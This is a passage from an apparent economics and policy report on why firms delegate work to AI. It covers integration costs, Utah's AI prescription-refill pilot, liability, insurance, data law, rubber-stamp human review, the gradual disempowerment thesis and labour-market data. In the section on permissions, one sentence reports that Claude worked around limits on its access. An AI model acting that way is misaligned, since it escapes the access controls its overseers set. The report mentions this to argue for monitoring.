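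Providing AI tools also strongly predicted use, but AI training did not. Training may still matter for delegation, since checking an agent's work is harder than asking a chatbot a question. Workers at firms with stronger personnel management also used AI more, even after the researchers accounted for country, worker characteristics and type of firm. Earlier research on computers found something similar. American-owned workplaces scored higher on management quality even in Europe, which suggests that location alone doesn't explain the difference.

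Encouragement may increase AI use, but a firm may also encourage AI because its staff already use it or because its work suits AI well. If encouragement does increase use, part of Europe's gap could close quickly, since encouragement costs almost nothing. European firms could still lag in delegation, which requires the more expensive changes.

Past gaps in technology adoption often lasted years. Demirer (2026) notes in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* that American shops adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years before European ones. Within Europe, the spread between countries in the share of firms using AI doubled from 2021 to 2025, which Bick and colleagues describe as a widening gap. But average adoption rose faster, from 8% to 20%, so the spread shrank slightly relative to the average.

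### Factories, telephones and the J-curve

Electricity is the usual historical comparison. Many early factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. Larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. In the United States this change took until the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

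The American telephone company AT&T took even longer to automate its switchboards. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) studies the company, where telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to introduce it only in the late 1910s, and automating this one function took nearly a century. The machines had to fit into a business in which almost every other activity depended on the operators.

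Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Measured productivity stagnates or falls while firms pay for reorganisation, then rises once the new arrangements work. The theory of Demirer and colleagues gives another reason for a slow start. Better AI may bring few gains until it is worth handing it longer chains of steps.

Two differences between AI and electrification favour faster change. Electrified factories needed new buildings, while AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already have. AI can also do some of the integration work, such as writing the software that connects two systems or drafting procedures from old emails. A third difference gives firms a reason to wait. A factory owner could expect a good layout to last for decades, but a firm that redesigns a department around today's AI may find within a year that it has divided the work badly.

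The J-curve also can't show that gains are coming, because a technology that will never produce them looks the same in its early years as one that will. The famous examples all come from technologies that succeeded.

### Can agents avoid the cost of integration?

Some AI agents can use the same screens and software as a person, so an employer could give one a clerk's login to the existing payment system instead of building a custom connection. If this cut the retailer's integration cost from $60,000 to $15,000, the break-even point would fall from 5,000 requests a year to 1,250. A shop with 2,000 requests would go from losing $12,000 a year to gaining $3,000, while the retailer, with 50,000, would gain only 8% more. Such agents should matter most for small firms and infrequent tasks, where fixed costs are the main obstacle.

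Robotic process automation (RPA), an earlier technology that was also expected to take over office work, uses scripted bots to click through ordinary office software. Armstrong and Shah report that firms adopted it slowly, partly because routines kept changing and partly because technical staff had to work closely with people who understood the process to design a bot. They consider the AI agents they observed an incremental step beyond RPA.

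That judgment may already be out of date, because companies in the study began discussing agents only near the end of the research, and agents have improved greatly since. If a button moves, an RPA bot fails, but an agent given the goal can look for the button. Agents can therefore remove much of the work of connecting and reconnecting software, but someone still has to tell them the refund policy and who handles exceptions.

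Managing permissions may even take more work when the AI uses an employee's login. A custom connection can limit the AI to refunds under $100, whereas a clerk's login may also let it change a customer's bank details or read staff records. The organisation therefore has to create restricted accounts and monitor what agents do with them. Anthropic found that Claude had worked around limits on its access, so written instructions alone may not be enough.

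An AI agent that imitates a clerk leaves the old process in place. The essayist Gwern argues that companies are so used to building their processes around people that they have to rethink those processes to benefit from new technology. He regards robotic process automation (RPA) as an absurd result of failing to do so. He expects such delayed changes to arrive abruptly, for example during a crisis.

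New companies could also force the change. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that their sample of established firms would miss competitors that organise work completely differently. An insurer that starts without claims clerks has no jobs to redesign or staff to win over, but it still has to write its own rules, earn customers' trust and obtain a licence.

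## How do liability and regulation limit delegation?

Authorising a drug refill is often routine, but in most of the United States AI may not do it alone, because the law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals. Raters scored this task as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing whether AI can take it over. Besides licensing rules, organisations have to consider who is liable for AI's errors, what data the law lets it see, and which decisions require a person.

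### Who may authorise a refill?

O\*NET lists the task under medical assistants, who usually have no authority to prescribe. They read the request, check the patient's record and inform the pharmacy, but a doctor or another licensed prescriber has to approve the refill, either individually or through standing instructions. AI could therefore save most of the working time without the power to approve refills.

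Utah Code's *Unlawful and Unprofessional Conduct* makes it illegal to practise a licensed profession without a licence. Utah has extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and physician assistants, but JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the statutes are still written for human prescribers. A clinic could therefore break the law by letting AI approve refills, even if the AI never made a mistake.

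### What did Utah's pilot change?

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the pilot in Utah's "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which the state suspends particular rules while a company tests a technology. Patients pay $4 and choose from about 190 medicines, mostly for chronic conditions. The AI asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

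Utah promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, but it did not license the AI. The promise is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement gives similar protection to clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber, so a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient. Other rules stayed in force.

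| Kind of rule | Usual position for a refill | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A licensed person must approve it | The state suspends enforcement |
| Liability | Prescribers and employers answer for negligence | Patients can still sue, but named prescribers are safe from state discipline |
| Data protection | Patient data are confidential | Privacy law still applies, and Doctronic may not sell user data |
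| Human oversight | A clinician decides each case | Review shrinks over three phases |

In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the physician checks each one soon afterwards, and in Phase Three, clinicians check only a random sample. The AI's work therefore counts as delegated only from Phase Two onwards.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in Phase One seven months after launch. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 31% of its refusals too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the AI therefore recommended about six renewals that the first reviewer did not accept, and sent about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily in the reviewers'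 judgment.

Doctronic also reports 97% agreement, but this counts the AI as right if either of two physicians agreed with it. Both judged from the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results, even though some of the listed medicines need blood tests for safe use. A physician who saw only the AI's summary could approve a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

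The pilot is also small. It received 2,317 requests from January to September, about eight a day, according to state data published by the Utah radio station KUER and cited in Nonalgorithmic. The AI completed fewer than 600 of those requests. Two physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals.

To leave Phase One, the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total (Deseret News, 2026). At the rate so far, fewer than 600 refills in nine months, that would take almost three years, but the agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended only once, by up to 12 more. Even if every request counted, the 2,317 requests would be enough only if they were spread almost evenly across the classes. The system can therefore leave Phase One before the agreement ends only if use grows quickly or the state relaxes the requirement.

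In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the state's Doctronic AI pilot, saying nobody had consulted them about it. The state refused. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. By October, Utah had similar experiments with three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

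### Should only people hold licences?

Licensing rules reserve some acts, such as prescribing a drug or representing a client in court, for licensed professionals, but usually let them use AI to prepare. This is probably one reason workers use AI much more for legal research than for prescribing. So better AI can keep raising a profession's exposure while the rules still stop its members from delegating the reserved act.

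The argument for human prescribers is that they can notice when something has changed since the last renewal. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's licensing board, says he often finds after six months that a patient's medical history or situation is different. The counterargument is that many patients have no doctor. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. For patients who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, the relevant alternative to renewal without a doctor is going without medication, rather than a careful annual examination.

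Utah's waiver is one way to change the law. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A company could also seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical technology. The federal health research agency ARPA-H will pay up to $9.2 million for an FDA-authorised AI agent that treats heart failure, according to Pennic's *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). FDA approval takes longer than a waiver but could allow a company to operate nationwide.

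Doctronic considers its AI prescription-refill service part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether it had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Future FDA leaders could decide otherwise, which is a risk for any hospital that builds its refill process around such a system.

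### Who pays when AI is wrong?

Where AI may legally do a task, the organisation that uses it is usually responsible for the result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The sum was small, but the same award to 10,000 customers would have cost the airline more than C$8 million.

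Professionals also answer personally for what they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations, including two who hadn't used the AI themselves. A law firm can let AI draft a brief, but it can't skip checking the citations to save money.

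For drug refills, responsibility is much less clear. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic point out that an automated renewal involves the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms deny that any doctor-patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Stanford's Michelle Mello says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid the same accountability.

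Contracts between AI developers and their business customers typically disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap damages at about what the customer paid over the previous year. A firm that pays $1 each for 10,000 tasks in a year could recover at most about $10,000. If each missed error costs $5,000, two errors would reach that limit, and the firm would bear the cost of any further errors.

Lawmakers are starting to move some of this risk back to developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It could help a patient who received a dangerous dose, but not a customer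 who was wrongly denied a refund by an AI system.

The proposed US SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

A law that made AI developers pay for some of the damage their models cause could increase or reduce delegation. A hospital or retailer would have less to lose from handing work to AI, but the developer might raise its prices or forbid customers to use its models for risky work. Delegation is most likely to grow if the developer can prevent errors more cheaply than its customers can, because the total cost then falls.

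### Can organisations insure against AI errors?

Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous loss into a predictable cost, but only if an insurer will sell it. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Its service is unusually easy to insure because it covers a fixed list of mostly low-risk medicines and a physician reviews the early cases.

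Many insurers are more cautious about general business use. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Other companies sell cover specifically for AI, such as the start-up Armilla, whose policies are offered through the Lloyd's market in London. They pay out when an AI system performs well below the level measured in initial testing, but don't necessarily cover errors the system makes at its normal rate.

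Insurers worry particularly about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and will almost always pay between $7 million and $13 million. If all the firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a fault in it causes this loss at every firm, the average annual payout is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. It has to hold far more capital, so it will charge more or exclude the risk.

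Insurers also need records of past claims to set a price, and firms that delegate little produce few claims. Utah's pilot could help, since Doctronic has to report complaints and known harms to the state. But a few hundred renewals provide very little evidence about an error that happens once in 10,000 renewals.

### What data may AI see?

Data protection law often restricts which AI service an organisation may use, without forbidding the task. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic generally needs a software company to agree by contract to protect patient records before the company processes them. A medical assistant may break the law by pasting a record into a personal chatbot account, even though using the same model through the clinic's contract would be legal. Security reviews and negotiations can delay such a contract, but most large organisations can eventually get one.

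The American Bar Association similarly advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into AI tools that learn from what users enter. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a defendant had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare material about his defence. A federal judge ruled that legal privilege did not protect the material, partly because the service's terms gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

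Confidentiality is harder to protect when workers delegate a whole task to AI than when they only use it for help. A worker who wants help with a letter can remove the client's name first, but an agent that handles the whole case needs the name, the file and often the payment details. Withholding data can also make prescription refills less safe, because a system that can't see a patient's blood tests can't detect that one is overdue.

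### Which decisions need a person?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the chance to contest the decision and have a human review it.

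Having an employee pass on the computer's answer may not be enough to avoid the EU's limits on automated decisions, set out in Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025 and now allows most automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records.

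The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law does not generally require these people to approve each result, so organisations can delegate work to the systems if someone monitors them.

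The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The duties therefore can't directly explain why European firms delegated so little before late 2026, although firms may have held back in anticipation of them.

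The Act also regulates assistance more lightly than delegation. A system in a high-risk field can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it only prepares a human's assessment or improves finished human work, as long as it doesn't profile people. An employer could use AI to convert job applications into a common format without taking on those duties, but would take them on by using it to rank the applicants.

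### When sign-off becomes a formality

A legal requirement for human approval does not guarantee that anyone thinks about the decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the reviews would take about 100 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

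Employers have an obvious reason to prefer the 100 hours, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake tend to speed up even without pressure. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also warned that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. Reviewers who cannot see the evidence, have no time to look at it or get into trouble for disagreeing mainly serve to take the blame for the system's mistakes.

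Nominal sign-off also distorts the figures on AI adoption. A survey might record an insurer's decisions as human work with AI assistance, even though its doctors approve whole batches without opening the files. By this report's definition, the insurer has delegated these decisions to AI. Where the law requires a signature, official data could therefore understate delegation for years. Requiring reviewers to record their reasons, and testing them with deliberately planted errors, would make the signature better evidence of real review, but would also use up some of the time AI saves.

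### Do these rules really hold organisations back?

Regulation clearly limits delegation in prescribing, since Doctronic could not have offered its service without a waiver. But Utah's experience suggests that permission alone doesn't produce much delegation. The state still requires a doctor for every renewal in Phase One, so nobody yet knows how many patients would choose a fully automated service, or how many hospitals would trust it.

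Comparisons of American states provide better evidence about privacy law, though for an older technology. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) examines hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records. State laws that restricted the disclosure of patient information reduced adoption by about a quarter, apparently mainly because records are less useful to a hospital that can't easily exchange them with others. AI depends less on such exchanges, so privacy laws may reduce its adoption less.

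For AI use in general, regulation looks less important. Few British firms told the ONS that it had delayed their adoption of AI. Bick and colleagues accounted for nearly all of the gap in AI use between American and European workers without any measure of regulation. However, their explanation relies partly on whether employers encourage AI, and a European manager who worries about the GDPR may be slower to encourage it. Both surveys also measure use, while most of these rules apply to delegation.

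Fear of regulation can discourage AI adoption even before a rule exists. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues ran a survey experiment with more than 1,000 American managers, telling some of them about proposed AI regulations. Those managers attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination, but were less willing to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software. The experiment predates ChatGPT and measured intentions rather than actual adoption, but a legal department that bans every chatbot because one of them stores data is reacting in a similar way. Clear guidance could remove this barrier to adoption without any change in the law.

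Rules can also encourage delegation by making it clear how organisations can avoid legal trouble. Margaret Woolley Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, said in a statement quoted by Government Technology that the state's AI office provides the certainty companies need. Evidence from health records gives this argument some support. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues found in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (2016) that privacy rules alone slowed the growth of networks for sharing patient records. But among states that subsidised these networks, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working networks.

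Utah's waiver offers limited certainty because the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A start-up can accept that risk to be first, but a hospital that would have to retrain its staff and rebuild its refill process has good reason to wait for a permanent law.

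## Which workplace measures bear on gradual disempowerment?

A hospital that waits for a permanent law before automating prescription refills keeps its doctors in charge of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence on people is much of the reason firms and governments serve human interests. If this is right, delegation is the most relevant workplace measure, because it comes closest to recording who makes decisions. Exposure and adoption bear on earlier steps of the argument, while pay and hiring show whether workers are losing bargaining power. So far, American data suggest that fewer young people are getting jobs in exposed occupations, but show no broad rise in unemployment.

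### The argument step by step

The thesis has four main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company.
2. AI can replace much of this work, including the thinking and deciding.
3. Competition rewards the replacement. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.
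4. Human influence then weakens without any AI seizing power. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies that need few workers spend their profits on lobbying.

A shop sells people coffee because they have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people the rest. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) suggests that AI could differ by competing with people in nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear.

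*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether organisations could take back delegated work. A furniture retailer could do so within days if it had kept two clerks who know the refund policy, but not if it had dismissed all its clerks and thrown away the manual.

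### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative economic disempowerment means that people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%.

workers' income before = 0.60 × 100 = 60

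workers' income after = 0.30 × 300 = 90

If workers' income rises from 60 to 90 but their share of all income halves, this is relative disempowerment, unless people make up the difference through what they own. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until everything workers buy costs twice as much, their 90 buys only what 45 did before. Workers are then a quarter poorer than they were at the start, and further price rises could lead to absolute disempowerment.

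Economic growth and average living standards are poor warning signs of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with rapid growth, which could hide the loss of influence.

### Would votes and ownership be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, objects to the gradual disempowerment thesis on the grounds that people with no work left to withhold could still elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute income to those who lose their jobs.

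The reply is that redistribution makes people depend on the state at the same time as the state stops depending on their taxes. Political scientists have studied a similar situation in "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government.

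Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Other established democracies might also survive losing income tax from workers. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so neither Norway nor Saudi Arabia shows what happens when a government hardly needs people.

Owning shares in AI companies might also protect people if dividends replaced their wages, but only those who own shares, and even they could lose power. Kulveit and his co-authors cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner who lets AI choose every investment also receives the income without making the decisions.

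The 2026 forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also criticises the first step, but from the opposite direction. It objects that the thesis assumes institutions already respond to people well enough to correct their mistakes. Kulveit and his co-authors claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If institutions are less aligned than that, people have less influence for AI to erode, but also weaker means of stopping the erosion.

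### Would comparative advantage protect jobs?

Many economists would object to the second step on the grounds that people can keep working even if AI is better at everything. According to *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on AI-controlled robots and vehicles, automation has historically moved workers towards tasks where they have a comparative advantage, meaning the tasks where they compare best with the machines.

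Suppose an AI system with a robot body can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. Reports sell for $5 each, so an hour of AI time is worth $500. If the AI cooked instead, each meal would cost $25 in lost report sales. A person could therefore earn up to $25 an hour by cooking, even though the AI cooks 20 times faster.

This protection lasts only while AI time is scarce. If companies build so many computers and robots that an hour of AI time costs $2, an AI can cook a meal for 10 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but nobody will pay them more than 10 cents an hour for it. The theory implies that people can find work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to cover their rent.

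Optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expect growth to create many new kinds of work. People may also pay extra for a human nurse or musician. It is unknown whether that would support most of the population. A forecaster should therefore watch pay as well as the number of jobs, and shouldn't take rising pay as proof of safety. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

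### Does slow diffusion answer the argument?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the most influential alternative to the gradual disempowerment thesis. It regards AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It expects AI's effects on society to resemble those of past technologies, which spread slowly and unevenly.

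In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes new AI methods from products, early adoption and the longer process in which people adapt to the products. He stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. A new model can therefore raise task exposure years before organisations change how they work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the view does not depend on any single model. The view's proponents found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters.

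The slow reorganisation of factories around electricity supports this view, as does the small number of American firms that have handed much work to AI. But slow diffusion delays the third step of the argument without refuting it. AT&T took almost a century to automate its switchboards, but it still replaced the operators. A loss of influence spread over 50 years would still be a loss, though people would have more time to respond.

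The deeper disagreement is about whether people would keep control as AI spreads. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but rejects their assumption that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Skorburg (2026) argues that AI's unreliability makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now. He worries more that organisations will make AI reliable by rebuilding human work around it. Kapoor and Narayanan also take unreliability seriously and, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

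Direct evidence for the third step would be that firms that delegate more take customers from firms that delegate less. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, even when the researchers tracked the same person over time. This suggests that delegation can raise output, but a study of one AI company can't show that its competitors would have to delegate too.

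### Could institutions keep each other in check?

People who lost power at work might use politics to win it back, since governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that these connections can also spread the loss of power. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes.

The tobacco case also supports the objection, because many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the lobbying. But those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers. The fourth step is the hardest to test because nobody has observed a society in which most institutions could manage without people.

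*Gradual Disempowerment* concluded in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Concern has since reached a wider audience. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported that researchers were calling for people to prepare now, and quoted one who described "a civilization-scale problem". These statements show how seriously some researchers take the risk, but they are not new evidence that disempowerment is happening.

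### Which measure tests which step?

No workplace measure tests the whole argument, but each one bears on part of it.

| Measure | Step it bears on | What a change would suggest | Why influence may not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | AI can replace people's work | People could become unneeded for more tasks | Organisations may not use AI for them |
| Adoption rises | Competition rewards the use of AI | Firms and workers rely on AI more | People may still make every decision |
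| Delegation rises | Influence passes from people to AI | AI decides, and people at most check | People may set the rules and be able to take the work back |
| Labour share or hiring falls | Institutions need people's work less | Workers have less bargaining power | People may keep influence through votes and ownership |

One measure can rise without the next one rising. A better model can make the retailer's refund work more exposed even if no clerk uses AI, and clerks who start drafting replies with a chatbot still decide every case themselves. If management later delegates refund decisions to AI, the clerks may move to harder complaints and earn more, because the work on those complaints now limits how many customers the retailer can serve.

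Exposure could also weaken workers' position before adoption rises. A manager might cite an AI system the firm has not bought as a reason to refuse a pay rise. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in human skills as soon as a task looks likely to be automated.

US government job forecasts correlate more closely with observed AI use than with estimates of what AI could feasibly do. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found that for every 10-point rise in an occupation's observed exposure, its projected job growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower. They found no such correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, which estimate feasibility. The relationship is slight, and these are forecasts rather than outcomes.

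The labour share is a broader measure of bargaining power. It has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, according to Kulveit and his co-authors, so a large and lasting fall would be striking. But weaker unions, foreign competition or ordinary machines can also reduce the share, so a fall would not show that AI was the cause. A steady share would not prove that people make the decisions either, since well-paid staff may simply approve what AI recommends.

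Kulveit and his co-authors therefore propose measuring AI's share of national income separately. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. These would measure delegation much better than a count of firms that use AI, but neither the Census survey nor the AI companies' logs include them.

### What do unemployment and hiring data show?

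Unemployment among exposed workers has not clearly risen. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the most and least exposed workers. Their method would have detected a rise in unemployment among the exposed from 3% to 6%.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) that newer official data had not changed the unemployment result. McCrory also found no occupation in which people use Claude systematically for every task. But he expected his assessment to hold for only 12 months, and proposed watching whether unemployment in exposed jobs starts to diverge from unemployment in other jobs.

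Hiring may change before unemployment does, because firms can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14% fall in job-finding among people aged 22 to 25, which may be an example. From 2024, the share of this age group starting a job in a highly exposed occupation each month fell by about half a percentage point, while the share starting one in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2%.

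The 14% fall is barely statistically significant, so a slightly different method or a few more months of data could make it disappear. The researchers also tested other outcomes and age groups, which made it more likely that one result would be significant by chance. There was no similar fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to education.

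The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, points in the same direction and uses a much larger dataset, the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses.

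The 19% is a gap relative to less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each started with 100 young workers, and the less exposed ones now have 110. A 19% gap means that the exposed occupations have about 89. Of the 21 missing jobs, 11 are a decline from the original 100 and 10 are growth that did not happen. Most of the 19% gap came from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving.

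The Chinese commentator 冷眸 (2026) writes in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that the gap widened from about 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a 16% decline after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. That figure was calculated differently, so it isn't a point on the same trend.

Two findings make AI a plausible cause. The declines were mainly in occupations where AI substitutes for people's tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI complements them. The gap also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap shrank when they accounted for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers present the gap as an early sign, not an estimate of AI's effect.

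Hiring was also weak for other reasons. McCrory attributes part of young people's difficulty finding work to a general slowdown since 2022, in which firms have hired and dismissed few people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* that American hiring was stuck near 50,000 jobs a month in November 2026. A slowdown like this hurts people looking for a first job most, whether or not AI contributes to it.

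Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates start their job search. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase on any of these comparisons.

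This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed, but not in the exposed occupation. Hiring in exposed jobs could therefore fall for years without raising graduate unemployment, even though these graduates earn less and have weaker prospects.

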